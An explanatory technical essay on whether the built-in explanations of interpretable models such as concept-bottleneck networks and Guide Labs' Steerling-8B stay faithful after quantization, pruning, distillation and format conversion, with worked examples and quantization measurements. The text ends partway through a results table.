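# Does a model's built-in transparency survive quantization, pruning, distillation and format conversion?

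## Transparent models and the altered copies people run

A neural network turns an input into an output by multiplying and adding a very large number of stored values, called weights. Ordinary training doesn't give these weights meanings a person could read, so even a model's developers usually cannot tell why it graded an x-ray or continued a sentence as it did. Some developers therefore build models in which the same calculation produces both the output and an explanation of it. An ability to explain outputs that comes from a model's architecture or training is called built-in transparency. A post-hoc explanation instead comes from a separate method applied to a finished model.

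A supermarket receipt illustrates the difference. The till adds up the lines to get the total, so the lines are the calculation, and a customer who crosses one out knows what the new total would be. If the till printed only the total, a friend could look in the bag and estimate the prices. Those estimates might be good, but they could also add up to the right total with two prices wrong, and the customer couldn't tell.

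In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) blame this weakness on training. They argue that post-hoc methods can succeed, but that standard training rewards only prediction and so does nothing to ensure it. They give the example of a probe, a small classifier that reads a concept from a model's internal state, which can be perfectly accurate even if the model never uses that concept. The team works at Guide Labs, a company that builds transparent models, so it has a stake in the argument, though the point about probes comes from earlier experiments by other groups. They claim only that built-in transparency covers particular questions about an output, and say that it leaves most of the network as opaque as before.

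An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes the computation of the model that produces it. Developers have tried to make explanations faithful in several ways, including concept layers, enforced sparsity and trained attribution.

### Three ways to build transparency in

A concept layer is a part of the network that expresses its internal state as amounts of named, human-readable concepts. The standard reference, *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), describes a classifier with two parts. The first, g, maps the input x to a list of concept values, and the second, f, maps those values to the label. The prediction is therefore f(g(x)), and the input can affect the label only through the concepts. Koh and colleagues built the classifier by resizing one layer of an ordinary network to have one neuron per concept, then training each neuron to match human annotations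 of its concept.

They tested this on knee x-rays, with ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing color. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can overwrite that value, and the predicted severity of arthritis changes accordingly. Accuracy fell only slightly or not at all. When the team trained both parts together, the x-ray model did slightly better than a standard network, while the bird model got 19.9% of species wrong, compared with 17.5% for the standard network. The concept layer got about 3% of bird attributes wrong, while post-hoc probes on the standard network got 9.3% wrong.

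The architecture forces every prediction through the neuron labelled "bone spur", but only training makes that neuron track bone spurs. Koh and colleagues warn that editing the concepts should not be expected to give meaningful results where concept accuracy is low. In language models, no fixed list of concepts holds everything needed to predict the next word, so models such as Guide Labs' Steerling-8B pass a residual to the output alongside the concepts. The residual is the part of the internal state that the concept layer leaves unexplained.

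Enforced sparsity makes a model transparent by leaving so few connections in the network that a person can follow them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, and they also limited active units to about one in four.

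One of their tasks was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Ten layers later, an attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. On average, such circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted text equally well. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones have a readable meaning, far more than in a dense model.

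A sparse model is readable, but someone still has to work out what its circuits do. Gao and colleagues spent roughly one researcher's working day on each circuit they interpreted by hand. Sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run, and the team had not managed to scale them past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable.

In trained attribution, developers train a model to identify what an output rests on, either in the training data or in the input. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, do the former. Their model, PRISM, holds a bank of learned vectors called prototypes, and training pulls each one towards a cluster of similar passages in the training data. To predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), the model compares its internal state with all the prototypes and keeps only the few closest. The scores for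 the candidate tokens are then a sum:

scores = W·r + a₁·W·p₁ + a₂·W·p₂ + …

Here p₁ and p₂ are the active prototypes, a₁ and a₂ are their strengths, r is the residual, and W is the matrix that turns internal states into token scores. A user can see how much each prototype added to a token's score and then look up the training passages near that prototype. In models of up to 1.6 billion weights, this design lowered average accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points.

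A model can attribute its answer to the input in a plain statement. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) train models to end an answer with a line naming the supplied information it depended on, or "none". They determine the correct line by testing the model itself. For example, if a user suggests an answer and the model gives it, the researchers withhold the suggestion and sample four more answers. If at most one still agrees with the suggestion, they count the suggestion as influential. If three or four agree, they conclude that the model would have given that answer anyway. They discard cases where two agree. Before this training, an open model called Qwen3-8B scored 0.49, where chance is 0.50. Afterwards it scored 0.86.

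PRISM's sum is the calculation that produces its scores, whereas the attribution line in Zhou and colleagues' method is text the model has learned to write, with no structural link to the answer above it. A damaged copy could therefore keep writing fluent attribution lines that are no longer true.

### Four ways to alter a released model

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with the skill and the license can make a variant, or altered copy. Most of what follows concerns four kinds of alteration.

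Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits, which rounds them. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, uses the simplest scheme, round-to-nearest. It takes a group of weights, finds the largest absolute value among them, and derives a step size s from it. Each weight w then becomes the nearest whole number of steps. With b bits:

s = (largest absolute weight) / (2^(b−1) − 1)

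rounded w = s × round(w / s)

Take a group whose largest weight is 0.80, and follow two of its smaller members:

| | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Largest whole number of steps | 127 | 7 |
| Step size s | 0.0063 | 0.1143 |
| A weight of 0.30 becomes | 0.3024 | 0.3429 |
| A weight of 0.05 becomes | 0.0504 | 0 |

Rounding to 8 bits changes the weight of 0.30 by less than 1%, but rounding to 4 bits changes it by 14% and turns the weight of 0.05 into zero. Since the largest weight sets the rounding step for its whole group, one outlier makes the rounding coarser for all the others. Schemes used in practice usually cause less error. Some choose the rounded values to limit the error in the layer's output, and many keep the more sensitive parts of the network at higher precision. In quantization-aware training, developers simulate the rounding during training so that the model can adjust to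 it.

Pruning sets some weights to zero or removes parts of the network. The most basic version, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero. Pruning half of the weights 0.80, −0.30, 0.05 and −0.02 leaves 0.80, −0.30, 0 and 0. The result can look like one of OpenAI's sparse models, which start with all their connections and lose most of them gradually during training, so the remaining weights can adjust. The pruned model, however, loses some of its connections only after training has finished.

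Distillation trains a new, usually smaller model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). Say the teacher completes "it can be fixed with a little…" with "help" at 60%, "glue" at 30% and "patience" at 10%. Training pushes the student towards the same percentages. Basic distillation uses only the teacher's outputs, so a student of the knee x-ray model could learn to reproduce every severity grade without having a neuron for bone spurs, unless its developers gave it a concept layer and trained that too.

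Format conversion rewrites a model's weights and computation for different software. The *PsyLite Technical Report* (2025), on a counselling chatbot, describes a typical case. The chatbot's developers used a ready-made script to convert their model from PyTorch, the framework in which most researchers train, to GGUF. This is the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers. They then quantized most of the model to 4 bits and a few key parts to 6, which cut storage by about 70%. A GGUF file holds the weights and their names, shapes and types. The instructions for computing with them are in llama.cpp, whose programmers have to write them for each architecture. If the new program carries out a step differently or lacks it, conversion can change the model even when every weight stays the same.

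### Why people run copies

People most often run altered copies to save memory. According to Google, loading the 31-billion-weight version of Gemma 4, its family of open models, takes about 69.9 GB at the original 16 bits per weight, 34.9 GB at 8 bits and 17.5 GB at 4 bits. The 16-bit version needs data-center hardware or several consumer graphics cards, while the 4-bit version fits on a single high-end card with some room left for the text being processed. Smaller weights also speed up generation, since a processor spends much of its time fetching them from memory. People also convert models because phones, browsers and Apple computers work best with different formats. Google supplies 4-bit Gemma files for llama.cpp, others for servers and phones, and a set of unquantized weights for people who want to convert them to something else.

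People other than the original developers do much of this work. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied the download history of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Among the most popular models there, the quantized share of downloads rose from 1.1% in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025. Three groups that mainly repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of downloads of recently created models. In its own survey of the field, Hugging Face (2026) concludes that such groups now influence a meaningful part of what typical users can run.

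Download counts are a rough guide to use. *The ATOM Report* (2026), another study of the open-model ecosystem, points out that automated systems inflate them, especially for small models, and that a large deployment may appear as a single download. Quantized models can also be hard to identify. Hugging Face has no single label for them, so *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what makes models popular there, searched names and tags for terms like "gguf" and "4bit".

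Two copies with the same label can also differ. *EvoCache* (Wang and Buyya, 2026) audited the 1,000 most-downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026. Of the 100 most popular language models among them, 61 came from at least two independent publishers. When different publishers offered the same model at the same quantization setting, they shared no identical file in 98.1% of cases. Some differences are trivial, such as the order of the descriptive data. But in a detailed comparison of 42 pairs of files, 23 differed widely because the publishers had used different calibration settings, which influence how the weights are rounded. Checking the explanations of one publisher's 4-bit copy therefore does not necessarily check those of another's.

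### What acceptance tests measure

People who make or choose a variant usually test it with a benchmark or with perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts text. The tester runs the model over a passage and records the probability it gave to each token that came next. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor would have 1. According to Duan, the usual practice is to accept the variant if its score stays close to the original's.

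To look inside a model, researchers usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool they fit to the model after it has been trained. The SAE splits the model's internal activity at some layer into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once, and approximately rebuilds the original activity from those few. Many features respond to something recognizable, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A researcher can run the same text through a model and its quantized copy, apply the same SAE to both, and see which features have changed.

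SAEs have the weaknesses of post-hoc tools. Madsen and colleagues cite evidence that SAEs fitted from different random starting points find different features, and that on some tests SAEs with random components do as well as fully trained ones. Few researchers have altered a transparent model and measured its explanations directly, so much of the available evidence comes from ordinary models read through an SAE, and it applies to a concept layer only by analogy.

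Even so, the gap in the usual acceptance test can be shown without any measurement. Suppose a concept layer gives an x-ray a severity score of 5, with 4 points from bone spurs and 1 from joint narrowing, and a quantized copy also reaches 5, but with 2 points from bone spurs and 3 from joint narrowing. The copy would pass every test of outputs. Something similar happens in practice: Duan found features degrading in a quantized model whose perplexity had improved. A changed explanation need not be false, since the copy may have come to rely more on joint narrowing, in which case its explanation is accurate. How closely a variant's explanation agrees with the original's, its explanation match, is therefore separate from whether the explanation is faithful to the variant. Matching outputs establish neither, so anyone deciding whether a variant still explains itself needs to know how each alteration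 affects both.

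## Writing down what the original model guarantees

A copy can only lose an ability that the original had, so any check starts by listing what the developer claims for the original. Steerling-8B is a good main example because Guide Labs has described its claims in detail. The company released the model in February 2026 and published a technical report in June. All the figures for Steerling come from Guide Labs' own tests.

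Steerling is a diffusion language model. Most language models write from left to right, but Steerling starts from blanks, called mask tokens, and fills in the ones it is most confident about first. It offers three kinds of explanation for its output. Input attribution ranks the prompt's tokens by how much they affected the output. Concept attribution divides the output's score among concepts. Training data attribution retrieves training passages that resemble the output. Madsen and colleagues do not claim or try to show that these passages influenced the output.

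### How Steerling-8B builds a score

At each position in the text, the main body of the network produces an internal state h, a long list of numbers. An ordinary model multiplies h by an output matrix to get a score for every token. In Steerling, a concept layer first splits h into three parts.

A small network called the known head reads h and gives each known concept an activation between 0 and 1. Each concept also has an embedding, a learned list of numbers as long as h. The model multiplies each embedding by its activation and adds up the results to get k̂. An unknown head does the same for concepts that the model found for itself during training, which gives û. The residual, ε, is whatever the two heads have left over:

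k̂ = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + …

û = u₁U₁ + u₂U₂ + …

ε = h − k̂ − û

The model then adds the three parts together to get a rebuilt state, h̄ = k̂ + û + ε, and passes this to the output matrix. Since that last step only multiplies and adds, the score of any token y splits exactly:

score of y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

Concept i contributes kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y), where W_y is the row of the output matrix for token y and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products.

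Guide Labs' *Steerling*, the software package for running the model, has 33,732 known concepts and 101,196 unknown ones. At each position the model uses only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones, so the explanation of a token's score has at most 160 concept terms plus the residual.

The names of the known concepts come from a labelling system called Atlas. A language model wrote about 500 million short tags for 44 million passages, and the Atlas pipeline grouped the tags into concepts such as "Mediterranean cuisine" or "state elections". Guide Labs then trained a second model to label more than a trillion tokens of training text. Most of these labels apply to a whole passage and don't show which word in it a concept occurs at. The unknown concepts had no labels in training, so people can only try to name them afterwards. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable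 Concepts in Steerling-8B* presents a sample of 50.

### Five conditions, and what secures each one

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training procedure produces models that meet five conditions. What each condition depends on matters when checking an altered copy, because the alteration may undermine some conditions and leave others intact.

| Condition | What it requires | What secures it in Steerling |
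|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The concepts are part of the calculation that produces the score | Arithmetic |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts how the score changes when someone edits a concept or removes an input token | Arithmetic for concepts, learned weights for input tokens |
| Validity | Training has prepared the model for such edits | Learned weights |
| Interpretation | Each concept's description fits what the concept encodes | Learned weights and outside labels |
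| Coverage | The concepts account for at least a chosen share of the score | Learned weights |

Agreement has a precise definition. Let Δ be the change in a token's score when someone edits the model's state and runs it again, and let Δ′ be the change that the explanation predicts without a second run. The two may differ by at most a tolerance ξ:

|Δ − Δ′| ≤ ξ

Madsen and colleagues put ξ at zero for a concept layer that adds its parts together. If a concept contributed 2 points to a score, removing it while holding everything else fixed lowers the score by exactly 2. This would be true even if the weights were random. Rounding the weights changes the size of each contribution, but the contributions still add up to the score. Nativeness and agreement therefore survive any alteration that leaves the steps of the calculation in place.

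Validity has to be learned in training. When Guide Labs tried to steer an early version of the model by adding a concept's embedding to its internal states, some of the rarer concepts never activated, however strong the edit, because the model had not been trained with such edits. The team then added short phases of training on exactly this kind of edit. An altered copy could lose what the model learned in those phases, and no one could detect that loss from the formula for the score.

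Interpretation depends on the weights and on a separate table of concept descriptions that Guide Labs supplies. The known head must still activate the "state elections" concept for text about elections, and the user needs the table to look up that concept's name from its number. Training data attribution needs more outside material. It searches an index of passages that a different model encoded, using a small network to translate Steerling's internal states into that model's terms. Guide Labs fitted this network to the original Steerling, so if a copy's internal states have shifted, the search may return different passages even though the index is the same.

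The definition of coverage doesn't set a minimum share. A developer or deployer who wants to use coverage as a pass mark has to choose one, preferably before measuring the copy.

### Four measurements to record

Madsen and colleagues give four metrics for these conditions. The values of these metrics for the finished base model are the natural baseline for a copy, although some are more informative than others.

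Concept contribution measures coverage. It is the share of an output score that comes through concepts and not through the residual:

concept contribution = (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

The tester averages this over many predictions on text that the model hasn't seen. Steerling scores 0.876. The numerator includes the unknown concepts, so a high value does not mean that the named concepts contributed most. The vertical bars, which turn negative values positive, can also inflate the result. If the known concepts add 10 points to a score, the unknown ones subtract 9 and the residual adds 3, the concept contribution is 19/22, or 86%, even though the concepts together supplied only 1 of the 4 points in the final score.

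Concept loss measures how well the known head detects the labelled concepts. The tester first combines the activations across a passage into the probability that the concept appears at least once, so activations of 0.5 at two tokens give 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The loss then penalizes the gap between this probability and the label, averaged over all known concepts. Steerling's loss is 0.002, but this low value is hard to interpret because almost every concept is absent from almost every passage. Suppose 10 of the 33,732 concepts apply to each passage. A head that gave every concept the same probability, 10 in 33,732, regardless of the text would have a loss of about 0.0027.

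Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports a more informative figure, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts. This is the chance that the head gives a higher score to a randomly chosen passage containing a concept than to one without it. A head that ignored the text would get only 50%, the same as guessing, though its concept loss might still look acceptable.

Concept independence loss measures how far k̂ and û rise and fall together. If they carry the same information, credit for an output can move between known and unknown concepts without any real change in the model. Steerling's loss is about 1.55, and zero would mean no linear relationship. The loss has no upper limit, and doubling every value in k̂ would quadruple it, so it is useful mainly for comparing a copy with its original.

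Known concept alignment measures whether the words a concept promotes match its name. The tester multiplies the concept's embedding by the output matrix to find the tokens it raises most, and an AI judge rates from 1 to 5 how well they fit the concept's description. Steerling averages 3.77. This test uses only the stored weights, so it can't detect a known head that activates the wrong concepts if the concept embeddings are intact.

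### Why damage to the concept heads leaves the text unchanged

The formula for the residual has a consequence that matters more for altered copies than any of these numbers. Substituting the definition of ε into the rebuilt state gives:

h̄ = k̂ + û + (h − k̂ − û) = h

Both concept terms cancel. The residual makes up the difference between h and whatever the heads produce, so the output matrix receives the same h as in an ordinary model. Madsen and colleagues state this identity when they explain what the residual does. It means that damaging or removing both concept heads in a copy would change the explanation but not the text.

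Suppose the internal state has two numbers, h = (3, 1), and the candidate token is "olive", whose output row is (1, 1). In the original model, the known concept "Mediterranean cuisine" gives k̂ = (2, 0) and the unknown concepts give û = (0.5, 0.5). In a damaged copy, the known head activates "state elections" instead and gives k̂ = (0, 1).

| | Original | Known head damaged | Both heads removed |
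|---|---|---|---|
| k̂ | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| û | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| ε | (0.5, 0.5) | (2.5, −0.5) | (3, 1) |
| Points from k̂, û and ε | 2 + 1 + 1 | 1 + 1 + 2 | 0 + 0 + 4 |
| Score for "olive" | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept contribution | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| Score if ε is left out | 3 | 2 | 0 |

All three versions give "olive" a score of 4. They also agree on the score of every other token, so they produce identical text and have identical perplexity. No benchmark of outputs, however large, could distinguish them.

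The damage here lowers concept contribution from 75% to 50%, but a slightly different fault would not change that figure. If the damaged head had produced k̂ = (0, 2), still through "state elections", the three parts would have supplied 2, 1 and 1 points, as in the original. Concept contribution would have stayed at 75%, even though the explanation would have included elections as a reason for writing "olive". A tester therefore has to check which concepts contribute as well as their total contribution.

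The identity covers only damage to the heads. Quantizing a whole model also changes the network that produces h, and that damage reaches the text. Damaged concept embeddings would also change h when a user steers the model, because steering adds those embeddings to the network's internal states. The identity also assumes exact arithmetic, but Steerling runs in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps two or three significant digits. Subtracting the concept terms and adding them back therefore leaves small rounding errors, which could occasionally decide a near-tie between two tokens.

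Steerling's released code behaves as the formula predicts. When its residual setting is on and nobody is editing known concepts, it calculates ε from h and adds it back before the output step. It also has a mode that skips both heads and sends h directly to the output matrix, which is equivalent to the last column of the table.

The effect of editing a concept depends on what the program does with the residual. Suppose a user of the original model sets "Mediterranean cuisine" to zero. In the explanation, that concept contributes 2 points, so the score should fall from 4 to 2, and it does if the program keeps the old residual. If the program recalculates the residual after the edit, the new residual adds the 2 points back and the score stays at 4. The released code instead leaves out the residual whenever a user edits a known concept, so the score drops to 1. To see the predicted fall of 2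 points, the tester has to compare the edited run with an unedited run that also leaves out the residual, which scores 3.

If a user edits only unknown concepts with the residual setting on, the code does recalculate the residual, which cancels the edit. A comment in the code limits edits to known concepts, so users who follow it may never encounter this. But someone testing a copy could easily blame quantization for an edit that would have had no effect on the original either.

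In Guide Labs' design trials, compression substantially weakened the explanation but left the usual scores unchanged. The embeddings of the unknown concepts take up a lot of memory, so the team tried storing them as the product of two much smaller matrices. At Steerling's full size, this makes them about 15 times smaller. In trial models of about 1.5 billion weights, the compressed and uncompressed versions did equally well on every measure of text prediction and general ability. But concept contribution fell from about 0.90 to 0.80, because the residual carried what the smaller matrices couldn't express. The team trained each version from scratch, so the trial doesn't show what happens when someone compresses a finished model.

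### Concept layers without a residual

A strict concept layer has no residual, so the output depends entirely on the concepts. The x-ray classifier of Koh and colleagues works this way, and so did an earlier Guide Labs design. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, December 2025) described a concept layer that passed only k̂ + û to the output matrix. In the "olive" example, damage to the known head of such a model lowers the score from 3 to 2. Removing both heads makes every score zero, so the model can no longer write.

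With a strict layer, therefore, if a copy's concept heads deteriorate badly, its text should deteriorate too, and a benchmark may catch it. Errors in several concepts can still cancel out, so good text doesn't prove that the explanation has survived. But the explanation can't collapse entirely while the text stays the same, as it can in Steerling.

Guide Labs kept the residual because removing it made the model worse. In another trial at about 1.5 billion weights, the version without a residual predicted text less well from the start of training and never caught up. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a short passage, it scored about 0.31, against 0.36 with the residual. Guessing scores 0.25, so removing the residual erased nearly half of the model's gain over chance. The concept contribution was necessarily 1.0, since there was no residual to count. Madsen and colleagues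 did not know how the performance gap would grow in larger models and decided not to risk removing the residual.

Guide Labs' other results make the drop in performance look smaller. Ismail and colleagues reported that models with the strict layer came close to ordinary models in average accuracy on five benchmarks, especially at larger sizes. According to the release announcement, removing the residual from the finished Steerling-8B had only a small effect on several tasks. These findings don't contradict the trial outright. A model that had a residual throughout training may have learned things it keeps after the residual is removed, and benchmarks with a few fixed answers are less sensitive than a direct measure of text prediction. But it remains unclear how much performance a strict version of Steerling would have lost.

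Removing the residual from the finished model also provides better evidence about Steerling's concepts than the 0.876 figure does. The model then has only k̂ + û to work from, so it can do well only if those terms carry the information it needs. Running a copy without its residual temporarily makes it a strict model, so damage to its concept heads can show up in its text.

### A faithful explanation may still differ from the original's

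Steerling satisfies one part of faithfulness almost automatically, because the contributions of the concepts and the residual always add up to the score, in both the original and the damaged copy. But an exact split doesn't show that the concepts are meaningful, and Madsen and colleagues warn that a large residual can leave the split "algebraically exact but practically vacuous."

Suppose an altered copy explains "olive" by "state elections" where the original gave "Mediterranean cuisine". The known head may be damaged and misread an internal state that is still about food. The sum is then correct, but the explanation is misleading because the name no longer fits what the state contains. Alternatively, the alteration may have changed the network before the concept layer, so that the state now contains more about elections, perhaps because the copy gives more weight to an earlier sentence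 about a vote. The head then reads the new state correctly, so the copy has a faithful explanation but a poor explanation match, and the fault lies in what the copy computes. We can't distinguish these cases from the explanations alone, but comparing the internal states helps, because h stays the same when only the head is damaged.

The opposite can happen too. Suppose the alteration changes h from (3, 1) to (3, 2), and both heads give the same answers as before. The copy lists the same concepts with the same contributions, so a comparison of concepts finds no difference from the original. But the score rises from 4 to 5 because the residual now supplies 2 points instead of 1, and concept contribution drops from 75% to 60%. Something new is influencing the output, and it isn't in the list of concepts. Most displays would show only the top few concepts, so a user would have no way of noticing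 the change.

Whether a copy's explanations need to match the original's depends on the deployment. A hospital that approved a model because of how it reasons may need the copy to give the same explanations as the original. Someone investigating a strange answer from the copy needs to know what the copy did, even if the original would have done something else. A copy can pass one of these tests and fail the other, so whoever writes the guarantees should decide which one the deployment requires.

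Unknown concepts are harder even to compare. Guide Labs points out that a model's internal activity can be split up in infinitely many ways and that nothing in the activity makes one of them correct. The company uses this to argue against post-hoc methods, but it also applies to Steerling's own unknown concepts, because they had no labels in training. A quantized copy keeps the original's numbering, so a tester can compare unknown concept 500 in both models. A newly trained model may split the same activity differently, in which case its unknown concept 500 need not correspond to the original's.

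### Training on labels and the problem of concept leakage

An early objection to Steerling was that training concepts to match labels might only make the model look interpretable. The known head would learn to produce the labels its trainers wanted, while the decisions came from other parts of the model. If so, even explanations that a copy preserved perfectly would not show how the model makes its decisions.

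The simplest version of this worry, that the concepts are mere decoration, can't be true of a strict concept layer, because the concepts supply the whole score. This argument is weaker for Steerling because of the residual. In normal use the concept terms cancel, and the text would be the same without them. The evidence that Steerling's concepts matter therefore has to come from experiments. Besides the test that removed the residual, Guide Labs steered a version from late in the first stage of training by adding the embeddings of 72 randomly chosen concepts. An AI judge rated how strongly the text expressed the chosen concept, from 0 to 2. The average rose from 0.03 without steering to 1.07 with it, although the writing became somewhat less fluent. The embeddings evidently affect what the model writes, but this doesn't establish that the known head activates the right concepts when nobody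 is steering.

Even in a strict layer, a concept's activation can carry information that its name does not mention, a fault known as concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also encodes gender. The model might activate it slightly more for text about men, and later use that difference to choose a pronoun. The explanation would credit "sports" with the correct number of points, and removing the concept would change the score by exactly that number, but a reader would not know that gender was involved.

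Training rewards the model for predicting text, so if slightly distorted activations improve its predictions, training will tend to distort them. Koh and colleagues had already tried to prevent this by training the part that predicts labels on the true concept values, so that it can't learn to rely on information hidden in the predicted values. Guide Labs used a partial version. At the start of training, it always replaced the known head's activations with the correct labels before they reached the output. It did so less often as training went on, and by the end the model used only its own activations, as it must when no labels are available. The other safeguards are the concept loss, which keeps activations close to the labels, and the independence loss, which discourages overlap between known and unknown concepts.

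None of the four metrics tests for leakage directly. A "sports" concept that also encodes gender could still detect sports accurately, promote sporting words and contribute a large share of many scores. So if the original leaks, a copy can match all its measurements and leak too. Anyone listing the original's guarantees should record that the contributions are exact, but that the names are only as reliable as the labels and training behind them.

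The concept layer also explains only the last step, from h to the scores, and not how the earlier layers computed h. An input attribution can connect the output to the prompt, but it summarizes the layers in between and doesn't make them readable either.

### Guarantees from masks and from sparsity

The guarantee for input attribution comes from how Steerling was trained and doesn't depend on the concept layer. A tester can measure how much a word in the prompt mattered by comparing the output's score with and without it. If the tester replaces the word with zeros or a random word, an ordinary model may react to the unusual input, and the change in score is then a poor measure of the word's importance. With Steerling, the tester can replace the word with a mask. Steerling was trained entirely on filling in masked text, so this kind of input is familiar and the model has learned to treat a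 mask as missing information.

Steerling calculates the attribution with integrated gradients. It moves in small steps along a straight line from the mask's embedding to the word's embedding, measures how sensitive the score is to a further move at each step, and averages the results. The model was trained on both ends of this line but not on the mixtures in between, and a finite number of steps gives only an approximation. The guarantee is therefore that comparing the word with the mask makes sense, not that the split among concepts is exact.

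The mask's meaning depends on weights throughout the network rather than on any single component. A copy could lose its concept heads and still support this form of attribution, since the calculation requires only the path from the input to the score. But the attribution may become less reliable if quantization or retraining changes how the network responds to masks, even though the formula is the same.

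Weight-sparse models such as OpenAI's offer a different guarantee. Nothing can pass through a connection whose weight is zero, so a complete list of the nonzero weights shows every direct route by which one unit can influence another. This holds for any copy that keeps the zeros, but a neuron that responded to quotation marks in the original may not do so in the copy, even if its connections survive.

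## Quantization: what rounding does to concepts and features

In a quantized copy of Steerling, the concepts and the residual still add up to the score, but rounding can change which concepts appear in that sum and how much each contributes. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of this on a language model with a concept layer, so any conclusions about such models have to be inferred from ordinary ones.

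### From a rounded weight to a different explanation

Quantization first introduces error in the weights. When Duan rounded Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, the average relative error in the weights was 1.2% at 8 bits and 21% at 4 bits. Removing one bit roughly doubles the distance between the allowed values, which also roughly doubles the typical error.

A unit in the network adds up thousands of products of weights and inputs. Some weights round up and others round down, so part of the error cancels, and the internal state usually moves less than the weights do. Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, measured how far internal states moved in two models of about 2 billion weights, using the popular quantization library bitsandbytes. Averaged states moved by 2–3% under its 8-bit scheme and by 7–11% under NF4, a 4-bit format designed for the way weights are usually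 distributed. States at single tokens probably move more, because averaging also cancels some of the error.

The known head then converts the shifted state into concept activations. Steerling computes each one with a sigmoid, as *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes. This function squeezes a raw score z into the range from 0 to 1:

activation = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If rounding raises z by 0.1, an activation of 0.90 rises by 1% to 0.91, while an activation of 0.030 rises by 10% to 0.033. Weak concepts therefore change more in proportion to their size. They may also fill the last of Steerling's 32 places for known concepts.

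Suppose that in a passage about cooking, "farmers' markets" is in 32nd place and "import tariffs" is in 33rd. Rounding lowers the raw score of "farmers' markets" by 0.05 and raises that of "import tariffs" by 0.05:

| | Farmers' markets | Import tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| Activation in the original | 0.030 (32nd) | 0.029 (33rd) |
| Activation in the copy | 0.029 (33rd) | 0.030 (32nd) |
| Points per unit of activation | 10 | −5 |
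| Contribution in the original | 0.30 | 0 |
| Contribution in the copy | 0 | −0.15 |

Both activations changed by less than 0.002. If the model had kept every concept, each contribution would have changed by only about 0.01 points. Because of the cut-off, the explanation loses 0.30 points and gains a new concept with a negative contribution. In Steerling, the residual makes up the difference and the text stays the same. In a strict concept layer, the score would fall by 0.45.

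How much these swaps matter depends on how strong the 32nd concept usually is. If only a few concepts apply to a passage, the last places go to concepts with tiny activations, which may swap constantly with little effect on the score. A display of the top five concepts has its own cut-off, where swaps involve larger contributions and are easier for users to notice.

Near-ties can be found in advance. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026), one 8-bit conversion of the image classifier ResNet-50 changed the winning label on 51 of the 200 images where the original's decision had been closest, compared with 10 of 200 random images. By analogy, someone could run the original Steerling alone, record the gap between the 32nd and 33rd activations at each position, and expect most swaps where the gap is small. Those swaps are also the least worrying, because the two concepts were almost tied.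 A concept that drops from third place to fortieth is a sign of more serious damage.

### Duan's measurements, from 8 bits to 4

The most detailed measurement of how rounding affects interpretable features comes from Duan (June 2026), who tested two ordinary models, Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-70M. Duan ran each original and its rounded copies on the same Wikipedia text (200,000 tokens for Pythia and 500,000 for Gemma) and measured their features with an SAE that other researchers had fitted to the full-precision model. The SAE stayed frozen, so any difference in a feature's activity came from the rounding.

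For each feature, Duan calculated the Pearson correlation between its activations in the original, x, and in the copy, y, across all the tokens:

c = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² )

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages. A feature survives if c is above 0.9. Duan classes it as degraded if c is between 0.5 and 0.9, and as damaged if c is lower. An invented feature on five tokens shows how this works:

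| | Activations on five tokens | Correlation with original | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0, 4, 0, 2 | 1.00 | – |
| Copy with every activation halved | 0, 0, 2, 0, 1 | 1.00 | Survived |
| Copy with activity on the wrong tokens | 0, 2, 3, 1, 2 | 0.78 | Degraded |

The halved feature counts as surviving because uniform changes of scale don't affect correlation. In a concept layer, halving an activation would halve that concept's contribution, so a concept could survive by this measure even if its importance in the explanation changed considerably.

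Duan counted only features that were active on more than one token in 1,000, which left 5,688 in Pythia and 7,144 in Gemma. These are the results:

| Bits | Gemma: survived | Gemma: degraded | Gemma: damaged | Gemma: change in perplexity | Pythia: survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% | +2.6% | 98.3% |
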